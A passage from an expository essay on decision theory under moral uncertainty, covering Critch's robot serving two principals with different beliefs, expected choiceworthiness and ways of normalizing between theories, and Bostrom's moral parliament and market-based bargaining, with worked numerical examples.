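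The robot can't be money-pumped, because its later choices carry out its original plan. If it ranks policies by the sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, its preferences can even be complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy Independence. But they violate state independence and dominance. Cutting the cake in half scores 40, while giving all of it to either person regardless of colour scores 30. The robot therefore ranks half each above what the bet delivers if the cake is red, and above what it delivers if the cake is green. Yet it prefers the bet, which scores 27 + 27 = 54.

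Outsiders can also profit from the disagreement. Suppose a bookmaker charges Alice £80 for a ticket that pays £100 if the cake is red, and charges Bob £80 for one that pays £100 if it is green. If they value money in proportion to the amount, each expects to gain £10, but together they are certain to lose £60, which they could avoid by betting with each other instead.

The cake has the same structure as the duel. Whatever colour the cake is, giving it all to one person produces less total utility than sharing it, and Alice and Bob can't both be right to expect more than 20 from the bet. Whether the group should take the bet seems to depend on the group's purpose. Two people who can each refuse to sign have no reason to accept a contract that both consider worse than the bet. A government that decides for its citizens has less reason to choose a policy whose appeal depends on some of them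 being wrong.

Members who disagree may also have reason to share information rather than bet. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier paper on the same result, Critch (2017) points out that the theorem assumes the members know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. If Bob has seen the baker's order book, Alice should want to know what is in it, and might give up some of her weight to find out.

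### When the difficulty disappears

If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal, so the ratio of their weights never changes and the agent maximises a fixed weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Mongin and Pivato show that if the members instead have the same utilities, the group can keep that utility function and average their probabilities without violating the Pareto principle in any single decision, though the problems with learning remain.

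A person who is unsure which moral theory is true can usually apply her own factual beliefs to every theory. When James divided his donation between a poverty charity and an animal charity, the theories differed on how much people and animals matter, but he can use the same factual estimates of how many of each a pound would help. The theories then assign different utilities to the same lotteries, and the impossibility results don't apply.

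Some moral outlooks include factual claims. A religion, for example, may both predict events and prescribe how to live. If its predictions come true, a person may reasonably become more confident in its morality as well, and her credences then change by the same formula as the robot's weights. But she is learning in the ordinary way, because she is unsure which outlook is true, whereas Alice and Bob each keep their own values whatever colour the cake turns out to be. Critch suggests that a shift towards one set of values might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question to someone who updates this way, although many philosophers would call it a mistake to learn what ought to be from what is.

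## Weighting moral theories by credence

A person who is unsure which moral theory is true can treat this uncertainty the way she treats uncertainty about the weather. She multiplies the value each theory gives an option by her credence in the theory, adds up the results, and picks the option with the largest total. If her credences are p₁, …, pₘ, and Vᵢ(a) is the expected value of option a according to theory i, the total is

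p₁V₁(a) + … + pₘVₘ(a).

This is the option's expected choiceworthiness.

*Uncertain Values* (Riedener, 2021) gives the example of Raphael, who has one painkiller and can relieve either Martha's mild headache or a donkey's much greater pain. He isn't sure whether animals matter morally. Suppose treating Martha is worth 1 whichever theory is true, and treating the donkey is worth 4 if animals matter and 0 if they don't. If Raphael's credence that animals matter is 30%, the expected choiceworthiness of treating Martha is 1 and that of treating the donkey is 1.2. He should therefore treat the donkey, even though he thinks doing so is probably worth nothing.

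### Riedener's argument

Riedener defends this rule with a theorem much like Harsanyi's. He considers lotteries over pairs, where each pair consists of a moral theory and an outcome. One of Raphael's options, for instance, gives a 30% chance that animals matter and the donkey feels better, and a 70% chance that only humans matter and the donkey feels better. The theorem has three premises:

1. Each theory's ranking of ordinary lotteries satisfies the VNM axioms.
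2. The ranking that the uncertain person ought to have, over lotteries of the new kind, satisfies them too.
3. For fixed credences, if two options are equally good according to every theory she has some credence in, they are equally good for her. If one option is at least as good on all these theories and better on some, it is better for her.

By the second premise, there is a utility function u(i, x) for pairs of a theory and an outcome, and she ranks lotteries by its expected value. Now take the lotteries in which theory i is certain to be true. By the third premise, she ranks these exactly as theory i does. If Gᵢ is the theory's own value function, u can therefore differ from it only in its unit and zero point:

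u(i, x) = sᵢGᵢ(x) + tᵢ,

where sᵢ is positive. When she compares options that she could actually choose between, her credences are the same for all of them, so each tᵢ adds the same amount to every option. She therefore ranks her options by the sum of pᵢsᵢVᵢ(a).

The numbers sᵢ determine how a unit of value on one theory compares with a unit on another. Riedener stipulates this comparison, since he doesn't think we can discover it by examining what we already mean by "value". On his definition, two differences in value are equally large if they count equally in the uncertain person's ranking. If Raphael ought to be indifferent between his options when his credence that animals matter is 25%, then the difference between the options is three times as large on the theory that animals matter as on the other, because 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. When value is measured this way, all the sᵢ are equal, and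 the rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness.

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected that this kind of definition assumes what it is supposed to prove. Riedener replies that most of the result comes from the axioms. They already rule out following whichever theory is most likely, which violates the third premise when that theory is indifferent and another isn't. Using a second theory to break the ties satisfies the third premise but violates continuity. The definition adds only that no theory gets extra weight beyond its credence. This answers the charge of circularity, but the theorem helps Raphael less than it seems to, because he has to know at what credence he should switch from Martha to the donkey before he can say how the theories' units compare, and that was his original question.

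### One person and several theories

The VNM axiom of Independence seems easier to assume for one uncertain person than for a group. Suppose a person has equal credence in two theories, option x is worth 0 on the first and 31 on the second, and option y is worth 30 and 0. If she averages the square roots of the theories' expected values, x scores 2.8 and y scores 2.7, but a coin toss between them scores 3.9, so she violates Independence by preferring the toss to both. Diamond's hospital had a reason to toss a coin, because Ann and Ben each had a claim to a chance of the kidney. Moral theories have no such claims, and the toss makes nobody better off. There is also no loser who would gain by reopening the question afterwards, although the person can still change her own mind.

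The Pareto principle is also easier to defend for moral theories than for people. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve objected to it on egalitarian grounds. Suppose we can give two people 20 units of welfare each, or toss a coin and give the winner 31 and the loser 10. The principle favors the toss, because each person's expected welfare is then 20.5, but someone who cares about equality would regret the toss however the coin landed. Riedener points out that this objection doesn't carry over to moral theories, because an option can be worth 31 on one theory and 10 on another without anyone having less than anyone else.

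One could still reject the principle out of caution, by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the value of each final outcome. But then, oddly, someone who is certain that a single theory is true would choose a sure 20 over an even chance of 31 or 10, even though the gamble is better according to that theory.

Completeness is harder to defend. A single person can't put off acting until her theories agree, but choosing an option doesn't show that she ranks it above the alternatives. Riedener considers someone unsure whether beauty or welfare is what matters. Plausibly, some gains in beauty are neither larger than, smaller than, nor equal to some gains in welfare, since a little extra beauty wouldn't make the gain in beauty the larger one. If no differences in value were comparable between theories, she could rank one option above another only when no theory she has credence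 in disagreed. Her preferences would then have the same gaps as those of a group whose members all have vetoes.

She has a practical reason to fill these gaps, because using the same positive weights in all her decisions would protect her from losses like Jenny's. Any positive weights would do this, so she has a reason to adopt some common scale, but not a reason to choose any particular one.

### Finding a common scale

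Several philosophers, including John Broome, Edward Gracely and James Hudson, doubt that values are comparable between most moral theories. Average and total utilitarianism are a standard example. Suppose we are deciding whether to go from 8 billion people with an average welfare of 10 to 32 billion with an average of 5. The change would raise total welfare by 80 billion and lower the average by 5.

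We could assume that the two theories agree about the value of a world with one person, where the total and the average are the same. Even someone with 99% credence in average utilitarianism should then make the change, because 1% of 80 billion is far more than 99% of 5. We could instead assume that the theories agree about differences between worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people. A unit of average welfare is then worth 10¹⁰⁰ units of total welfare, so she should reject the change even if she has 99% credence in total utilitarianism. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that each assumption favours one of the theories. They want a scale that gives theories "equal say", so that two theories with the same credence have, in some sense, the same influence on what the person does.

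The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 equalising the range of every theory, by giving all their best options the same value and all their worst options the same value. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord object that this favours theories that sort options into two classes. Suppose Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism that limits how good or bad the world can be, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. If the ranges are equal, lying is as bad on the second theory as going from the best possible world to the worst is on the first, so she should tell the truth.

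They prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of a theory's values from their mean. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 possible options. The absolutist theory values 50 of them at 1 and the rest at 0. Utilitarianism values one option at 100, one at −100, 49 at 1 and 49 at −1. Lying to the murderer raises utilitarian value from −1 to 1.

| | Gain from lying (utilitarianism) | Loss from lying (absolutism) |
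|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 0.01 | 1 |
| Equal variances | 0.14 | 2 |

With 2% credence in absolutism, Sophie should tell the truth if she equalises the ranges (0.02 against 0.0098) and lie if she equalises the variances (0.138 against 0.04). Equalising the variances reduces absolutism's advantage but does not remove it, and with 7% credence she should tell the truth on either scale.

One argument for using the variance is geometrical. If there are n options, a theory's values for them are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A theory on which all the options are equally good has no influence on the choice, and the points for such theories form a line. If we measure a theory's influence by its Euclidean distance from this line, theories have equal influence when their values have the same variance. If we instead measure the distance between two points by their largest difference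 on any single coordinate, the same argument supports equal ranges.

A second argument concerns how much a tiny increase in a theory's credence would improve the person's choices by that theory's own standard. Under some assumptions about the decisions and theories that might come up, this improvement is the same for every theory only if the theories' variances are equal. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord leave open whether scaling theories to equal variance shows how they really compare, or is only a fair way to proceed when they aren't comparable.

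### Scaling over the menu

Lockhart equalised the ranges separately for each decision, using only the options on the menu. This is easy to do, but it can produce a cycle. Suppose a person has credence in three theories, which give her options these values:

| Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

As with voters whose utilities are rescaled for each menu, her choice between any two options is then a majority vote in which each theory's vote is weighted by her credence in it. A beats B with 0.65 of her credence, B beats C with 0.75, and C beats A with 0.60, which is a Condorcet cycle. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove that any method that equalises a statistical property of the values on the menu, such as their variance, has this problem.

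When all three options are available, the values in the table already run from 0 to 1. B scores highest with 0.55, against 0.525 for A and 0.425 for C. So she chooses B from all three options, but A if C is removed, which also violates contraction consistency.

An option that nobody would choose can also affect the result, as it did when Abdullah used Nash bargaining to award his grant. If he instead equalises the ranges over the menu, eradicating the disease beats handing out cash by 0.70 to 0.50. When the rat experiments are added to the menu, cash wins by 0.93 to 0.91. Ignoring dominated options, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest, again solves Abdullah's problem but doesn't remove the cycle, since none of A, B and C dominates another.

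Scaling over the menu also has the drawback of making every decision equally important under every theory. A small lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but if the only options are lying and not lying, the method makes the difference in value between the two options the same under both theories.

### Scaling over all possible options

If we use the values in the table on every menu, the cycle disappears. The person ranks B above A and A above C, whichever of them are available. When she chooses between A and B, theories with 65% of her credence prefer A, but each by only 0.5, which contributes 0.325. The other theory prefers B by 1, which contributes 0.35. Any fixed scale gives each option a single total, and totals can't form a cycle. (This assumes that the theories themselves value an option the same way on every menu.)

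To fix the scale, however, we have to decide which options to count. Suppose the second theory gives another conceivable option, D, a value of −1, and the other theories give it values between 0 and 1. If we include D when we equalise the ranges, the second theory's gaps between A, B and C shrink by half. The totals become 0.70 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.51 for C, so the person should now choose A instead of B, even if D will never be available. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about earlier work with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, states more generally that every way of scaling that leads to Pareto-optimal choices either makes one theory a dictator or depends on irrelevant alternatives.

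Computing the variance requires a probability distribution over options, which determines how much each option counts. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose using the person's prior credences about which options she will face, the ones she would have before seeing any evidence. They don't use her current credences because these change as she learns more, and a changing scale can lead her to choose A while knowing that she will soon wish she had chosen B.

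This keeps the scale fixed for any one person, but strangely, two people with the same options and the same credences in the same theories may have to choose differently because their priors gave D different probabilities. In practice, neither could calculate the variance. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this because they want a criterion for what the person should do, and don't expect her to work it out each time. For the Borda rule, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord had tentatively made the opposite choice.

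### Theories that are not VNM-rational

So far, each theory has had a VNM utility function. But a person may have some credence in a theory that judges every gamble by its worst outcome, or in one that finds some options incomparable. Both theories violate the VNM axioms, and if she became certain of one, she should presumably follow it and violate them too. Riedener limits his theorem to theories that satisfy the axioms. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this limit awkward, since a rule for moral uncertainty should cover every theory a person takes seriously, and they note that bargaining has the same problem.

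Maximin, the theory that a gamble is only as good as its worst outcome, can still contribute a number to a weighted sum. Suppose a person has equal credence in maximin and in the theory that one should maximise expected welfare. She can choose between 4 units of welfare for certain and an even chance of 10 or 0.

| | Maximin | Expected welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for certain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
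| Even chance of 10 or nothing | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 50% chance of 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 25% chance of 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

She prefers the sure 4 to the gamble. The last two rows mix each option with an equal chance of getting nothing, and there she prefers the mixture containing the gamble. Her preferences violate Independence, even though she ranks options by a credence-weighted sum.

We also need a way to assign maximin's numbers in the sum. We usually measure how much better one outcome is than another by the risks a theory permits us to take for the better one, and maximin permits none. Its ranking of lotteries would stay the same if we replaced 4 and 10 with 9 and 10. We could use the amounts of welfare, as the table does, or treat maximin as a theory that only ranks options and give it votes instead.

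Other theories violate Independence because they give weight to things besides the final result, such as whether everyone had a fair chance. Riedener includes the chance in the description of the outcome, as Broome recommends. This works for many theories, but not for one that is simply averse to risk. Continuity fails for a theory on which no amount of beauty makes up for even the smallest loss of welfare, and for one that ignores all probabilities below some threshold. Riedener thinks such theories are less plausible as long as the world is finite, but he doesn't claim we should give them zero credence.

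Incomplete theories are easier to include, because we can treat them as we treated Carol when she and her husband chose her career. The uncertain person calculates the expected choiceworthiness of her options once for each of the theory's value functions, and has a preference between two options only if the results agree on which is better.

This doesn't help with a theory that ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, because no function from options to numbers can represent such a ranking. Riedener excludes these theories by definition, on the grounds that "better than" is transitive, just as "taller than" is. But a few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, have argued that "better than" isn't transitive, and someone who finds their arguments even slightly persuasive gives some credence to a view that the weighted sum can't represent.

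### Small credences and enormous stakes

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that expected choiceworthiness is somewhat more prone to fanaticism than Nash bargaining. Suppose a person is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism. Her remaining credence is in a theory that agrees about the value of saving lives but forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. A lie is then as bad in expectation as losing a millionth of 10¹⁰⁰ lives, or 10⁹⁴, so if she maximizes expected choiceworthiness, she shouldn't lie even to save everyone on Earth.

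We do want the stakes to count for something. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a person with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is as bad as cannibalism. If she only slightly prefers the taste of meat, it seems right for her to avoid meat, although she thinks eating it is probably fine. The worry is about credences so small that we would expect her to ignore them.

Equalising the variances reduces the problem. If half of all possible options involve a lie, the gap between lying and telling the truth is about two standard deviations on the theory that forbids lying. If an agent has a credence of one in a million in this theory, it can rule out a lie only if the lie would do less good than about two millionths of a standard deviation on utilitarianism. If a standard deviation on utilitarianism is worth a million lives, that threshold is about two lives, so she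 may lie to save three people but not to save one.

It is also less clear that we should rescale the theories in this case. Average and total utilitarianism had no obvious common unit, so we needed to find one. Here the two theories agree about the value of a life, so rescaling them means ignoring a comparison we already have. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss the objection to equal say that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. If a theory implies that lying is extraordinarily bad, we should represent it that way, and if we find this absurd, we should lower our credence in it.

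Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that the problem isn't unique to moral uncertainty, because expected utility theory also allows tiny chances of enormous payoffs to dominate ordinary gambles. They cite an argument by Nick Beckstead that any way of avoiding this is "timid". Suppose we start with a sure benefit and repeatedly multiply its size by a huge factor while reducing its probability by 1%. If each step is an improvement, then by transitivity the last gamble is better than the sure benefit, even though after a thousand steps the probability of getting anything is about 0.004%. To avoid this conclusion, we have to say that at some step, no increase in the benefit, however large, makes up for a 1% reduction in its probability.

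Another reply is to limit how much value there can be. This stops the sequence, because eventually the benefit can't grow enough to make up for the lower probability. But a limit within each theory doesn't determine how the theories compare. Sophie's utilitarianism already had limits, and because of them, equalising the ranges let a theory with 1% of her credence determine whether she should lie to a murderer.

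She could instead give sufficiently outlandish theories a credence of exactly zero. This works for the rule about 10¹⁰⁰ lives if she is prepared to say that no evidence could support it, since Bayes's rule never raises a credence of zero. A credence of zero is harder to justify for Heiyau, who only suspects that insects might feel pain.

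## A parliament of moral theories

In a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a person who is unsure about morality should act as though her theories sat in a parliament. He was working on the idea with Toby Ord. A party's power in a parliament depends on how many seats it has, and it doesn't get more seats by having more at stake. By contrast, a theory with enormous stakes can determine which option has the highest expected choiceworthiness, even if the person thinks the theory is almost certainly false.

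Each theory gets delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the person does what they decide. Suppose she has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The egoists can win any vote, but the utilitarians can give up their influence on most issues in return for support on the few they think matter most. Bostrom imagines that she would donate part of her income to research on risks to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly.

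Bostrom has the delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although in fact the option with the most votes always wins. Because of this belief, even egoists with 90% of the seats have a reason to make concessions to win over a few opponents.

### Bargaining as if by lottery

Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the metaphor into a fuller proposal in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They mention several voting rules that real electorates use, such as plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins, and approval voting, in which voters can support as many options as they like. They tentatively prefer Bostrom's combination. Plurality voting alone would make any theory with over half the seats a dictator, and a real lottery could pick an option that almost every delegate opposes.

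In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals does, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. If she followed the theory she has most credence in, she would choose the pie, which she would enjoy most. She thinks the linguine is most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because most delegates strongly oppose the pie, some strongly oppose the linguine, and none strongly oppose the curry.

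We can follow the bargaining more exactly with two theories and three options:

| | First theory (70 delegates) | Second theory (30 delegates) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

If the delegates all vote for their favourites, A gets 70 votes and B gets 30. They think a lottery weighted by votes will decide, so the first theory expects 7.3 and the second 3.7. Suppose they agree instead to cast 40 votes for A and 60 for C. The first theory then expects 7.6 and the second 4.0, so both accept, and C wins the actual vote. If the person weighted the same values by her credences, she would choose A, which scores 7.3, over C, which scores 6. This fits Newberry and Ord's claim that a parliament is better at finding compromises than expected choiceworthiness.

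They add that some parliaments could choose a compromise that doesn't maximise any weighted sum. Suppose C were worth only 4 to each theory. A coin toss between A and B is worth 5.5 to each, so whatever the weights, A or B has a larger weighted sum than C. But the parliament they prefer wouldn't choose C in this case. Delegates who vote for their favourites already expect some mixture of A and B, and every such mixture is at least as good as C for at least one theory.

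If we remove B from the options, the first theory's delegates vote for A and the second's vote for C. No deal would help both groups, so A wins by 70 votes to 30. The person therefore chooses C when B is available and A when it isn't, which violates contraction consistency. Although B had no chance of winning, the second group's threat to vote for it persuaded the first group to compromise on C.

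When there are only two options and the delegates disagree, they have nothing to bargain over, so the majority wins however much the minority cares. Newberry and Ord point out that Condorcet's cycle then returns, which they call a major theoretical defect.

### Trading votes

In the comments on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a reader asks whether a parliament's choices amount to maximising a weighted sum of utilities and, if not, which of Harsanyi's premises it violates. Someone replies that Bostrom hadn't described the model precisely enough to analyse mathematically, but guesses that the parliament wouldn't be VNM-rational even if all its theories were. It might even choose differently between the same two outcomes on different occasions, depending on how the bargaining works. The commenter adds that Bostrom may not mind, since a person can also be unsure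 about the VNM axioms.

Another commenter supposes that the parliament always makes a Pareto-optimal choice. Then, leaving coin tosses aside, some weighted sum of utilities would have selected the same option. But this doesn't show that the parliament works by adding up utilities, just as the fact that 12 is 2 × 2 × 3 doesn't show that every calculation with the answer 12 works by multiplying primes.

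We can test both comments on a simple vote trade. Suppose a person has equal credence in three theories and is considering two measures, X and Y, whose values add up if she adopts both.

| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| Y alone | −2 | 5 | −2 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | −4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each measure fails by two votes to one on its own. But if T1 supports Y in return for T2's support for X, both pass, and T1 and T2 each gain 3. So the parliament prefers passing both measures to passing neither, and passing neither to passing X alone. It also prefers passing X alone to passing both, because T1 would rather gain 5 than 3 and T3 would rather lose 2 than 4. These preferences form a cycle, so the guess in the first comment is right.

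The second comment is right about each choice taken separately, but no single set of weights fits all the pairwise votes. Equal weights select both measures, a large enough weight for T3 selects neither, and a large enough weight for T1 selects X alone. The parliament prefers passing neither measure to passing X alone, so the weighted sum must give X a negative value. It prefers passing X alone to passing both, so the sum must also give Y a negative value. Both together would then have a negative value, yet the parliament prefers passing both to passing neither.

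The parliament's decisions depend on its procedure. Suppose it votes on X on Monday and Y on Tuesday. If T2 votes for X as agreed, X passes. T1 then does better by breaking its promise and voting against Y, since it gets 5 instead of 3. T2 can predict this, so it votes against X, and neither measure passes. If the agreement is binding, both pass.

If X is a bill and Y an amendment to it, the delegates vote first on the amendment and then on the bill. If they always vote for the option they like better, the delegates of T1 and T3 defeat the amendment, and those of T2 and T3 then defeat the bill. But if T1's delegates realise that X can't pass without Y, they vote for the amendment, and both measures pass.

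The parliament can also choose differently between the same two options, as the first comment suggested. With a binding trade, it passes X if Y is coming up the next day but rejects X if nothing else is on the agenda, even though adding X makes the same difference in both cases according to every theory.

Binding agreements don't settle which agreement the delegates will make. Before T1 signs with T2, T3 can offer to support X if T1 will oppose Y. Only X would then be adopted, which is better for T1 and T3 than adopting both measures. T2 can then offer to join T3 in opposing both, which is better for those two than X alone. T1 can then offer T2 the original trade again.

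The theories also keep bidding for each other's votes under Bostrom's imaginary lottery. If T1 and T2 vote for both measures and T3 votes for neither, T1 expects 2 and T3 expects to lose 2.67. T1 and T3 both do better if they vote for X alone while T2 votes for Y alone, because T1 then expects 2.67 and T3 expects to lose only 2.

Adding a third measure, Z, worth −2 to T1 and T2 and 5 to T3, can make the result worse. All three measures together are worth 1 to every theory. But T1 and T2 would vote to drop Z, T1 and T3 would then vote to drop Y, and T2 and T3 would then vote to drop X. The person would end up doing nothing, although every theory she has any credence in prefers all three measures to doing nothing.

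Newberry and Ord recognise that a parliament, like Jenny, can make a series of decisions that is worse than another series according to every theory. They say the problem disappears only if the parliament decides everything at once. The example adds the condition that the delegates can't reopen those decisions afterwards.

Some other rules would prevent the slide from three measures to none:

- Every theory has a veto. All three measures then pass as a package, and nobody can drop one. But if only X and Y are available, T3 blocks them, and the parliament has the same gaps in its preferences as the committees with vetoes.
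- One theory's delegates decide everything. The parliament is then as consistent as that theory, but the other delegates have no influence.
- Each delegate scores the options honestly on a fixed scale, and the highest total wins. With the numbers in the table as scores, X and Y each total 1, so the parliament adopts both. It also adopts Z.

Newberry and Ord observe that expected choiceworthiness is a parliament of the last kind. This parliament is VNM-rational if the theories have VNM utility functions and the scale never changes. It also leaves the delegates nothing to negotiate. By Arrow's theorem, a parliament that respects unanimity and uses only the delegates' rankings of each pair can't in general be this consistent unless it has a dictator.

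### Giving each theory a share of the money

Kaczmarek and colleagues replace the parliament with a market. Each theory owns a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in it, and can spend that share or make deals with the other theories. Nash's product rule determines which deal the theories make, and the disagreement point is what would happen if each spent its own share.

Someone torn between deworming pills and soup kitchens therefore splits her donation in proportion to her credences, as many philanthropists do. Maximising expected choiceworthiness leads to such a split only by coincidence. Kaczmarek and colleagues also question the argument that we should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, because a gambler can measure every result in dollars, while moral theories may have no common unit. In their view, a person who is unsure about morality should look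 for the best compromise among her theories rather than the best bet on which is true. They don't claim that these objections refute expected choiceworthiness.

The market also limits the influence of a theory with astronomical stakes. Suppose someone is about to give money to prevent malaria, but according to a religion she considers almost certainly false, saving a soul is vastly more important than saving a life. If she maximizes expected choiceworthiness, she may have to give everything to missionaries. In the market, the religion gets only a small share of her money, equal to her credence in it.

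Dividing the money can be wasteful when theories work against each other. In one of their cases, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which tells her to fund a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, which says it is wrong to create people and tells her to fund contraception. If each theory spends its half, the two programmes cancel out. Both theories see some value in bed nets against malaria. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and bed nets, the values are:

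- total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
- anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

Spending separately is worth 0 to each theory, and putting everything into bed nets is worth 3 to each. The product rule selects the bed nets.

But suppose the fertility programme closes. The utilitarian half of the money now goes to bed nets even without a deal, and the other half goes to contraception. This is worth −3.5 to total utilitarianism and 6.5 to anti-natalism, and no other division is better for both. So closing a programme that would have received nothing moves half of Jane's money from bed nets to contraception. Like the parliament, the market violates contraction consistency, because a theory's bargaining power depends on what it could do if the talks failed.

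Many moral decisions don't involve anything divisible. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the person's credence in that theory. Suppose ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns all those in the other. Blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. On one theory each life is worth 1, and on the other a canary's life is worth a quarter of a giraffe's.

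| | All lives count equally | A canary counts a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 18 | 9 |

If each theory has an even chance of deciding, the first expects 15 and the second 7.5. Both prefer to leave the shafts alone, and they agree to do so. (Kaczmarek and colleagues give the last option values of 16 and 8, which don't match the number of survivors, but the result is the same.)

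Sometimes the theories can't agree on anything. Suppose a person has 10% credence in a theory on which she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90% in one on which she must not. The lottery gives her a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. The philosophers' alternative is to let the theories bargain as though there will be a lottery and then choose whichever option is most likely, as Bostrom's parliament does. She then doesn't push the man, but in choices between pairs of options this version still produces Condorcet's cycle.

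In another case, George has saved for a car and could give the money away to save a child's life. He has a little credence in Peter Singer's view that keeping it would be seriously wrong, but his favourite theory permits either choice. Both views permit donating, so it seems that he should donate however little credence he has in Singer's. In the market, George donates the share of the money that belongs to Singer's theory. His favourite theory ranks the car and the donation equally, so he may do as he likes with the rest. This seems sensible, but it breaks one of the axioms that the three philosophers take from Nash, because George may spend the rest on the car even though donating everything is better on one theory and no worse on the other.

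They also try to answer the problem raised by Jenny's two decisions, by saying that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily consider four combinations of two choices, so she should bargain over them together. Nobody can settle a plan for the rest of their life, so Jenny needn't bargain over one. The answer works when Jenny knows about both decisions. If she hears about the donation only after making the other decision, she bargains twice and may make the choices that both theories dislike. As with the couple choosing a city, two people with the same theories and decisions may act differently because one heard about a decision sooner.

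Longer deals raise a further problem. Suppose Jane thinks she will probably never inherit anything. Her favourite theory might give up control of any inheritance to a theory in which she has 5% credence, in return for a little more of her salary. If she then receives a large inheritance, the deal requires her to spend all of it on what a theory she thinks is probably false recommends. She could instead follow only the deals her theories would have made knowing what she knows now. But then her favourite theory would keep the inheritance, and the other theory would have given up part of her salary for nothing.

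### Seating a theory that has no numbers

Newberry and Ord count it as an advantage that a parliament never has to compare one theory's values with another's. A comment on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* suggests another advantage: we can treat each theory as a black box that produces decisions, without knowing its utility function. This would help someone who takes Kant seriously but doesn't know how to write his ethics as a utility function.

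A delegate can vote with only a list of the options its theory permits, but it needs more than that to bargain. Before a Kantian delegate trades votes, it has to know whether it would rather prevent one lie or two broken promises. If the delegates bargain as though a lottery will decide, it must also rank lotteries. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider only theories that measure how large the differences between options are. Bargaining removes the need for a common scale, but each theory still needs a scale of its own. They make the restriction for simplicity, and don't explain how to bargain with a theory that only ranks its options.

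Theories that violate the VNM axioms can have delegates in the parliament, but those delegates may bargain badly and lose most of the influence their seats were supposed to give them. A delegate for maximin would trade away almost all its influence to stop a single delegate from voting for the outcome it ranks last. A delegate whose theory has a cyclic ranking would give up a vote for each step around the cycle.

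Doing without a common scale can also leave the person worse off. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman 2014) argues that most rivals to following one's favourite theory either need such a scale or are vulnerable to moral versions of the money pump. The parliament that dropped Z, then Y, then X shows how this can happen. Any fixed positive weights would have prevented it. Gustafsson later concluded that following one's favourite theory can also go wrong over a series of choices.

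Newberry and Ord think that intransitivity is almost necessary for avoiding fanaticism. They cite Beckstead's argument that the only other way to avoid fanaticism is timidity. They also admit that a full set of rules for the parliament may be as hard to find as the ideal form of government, since real parliaments differ in almost every respect.

The parliament's rules determine much of what a common scale would otherwise determine. Someone who doesn't know how T1's units compare with T2's may be relieved that she doesn't have to compare them. But she then adopts both X and Y if the delegates can make binding promises and neither if they can't, and it is hard to see why that is a better reason for her choice than a guess about the units.
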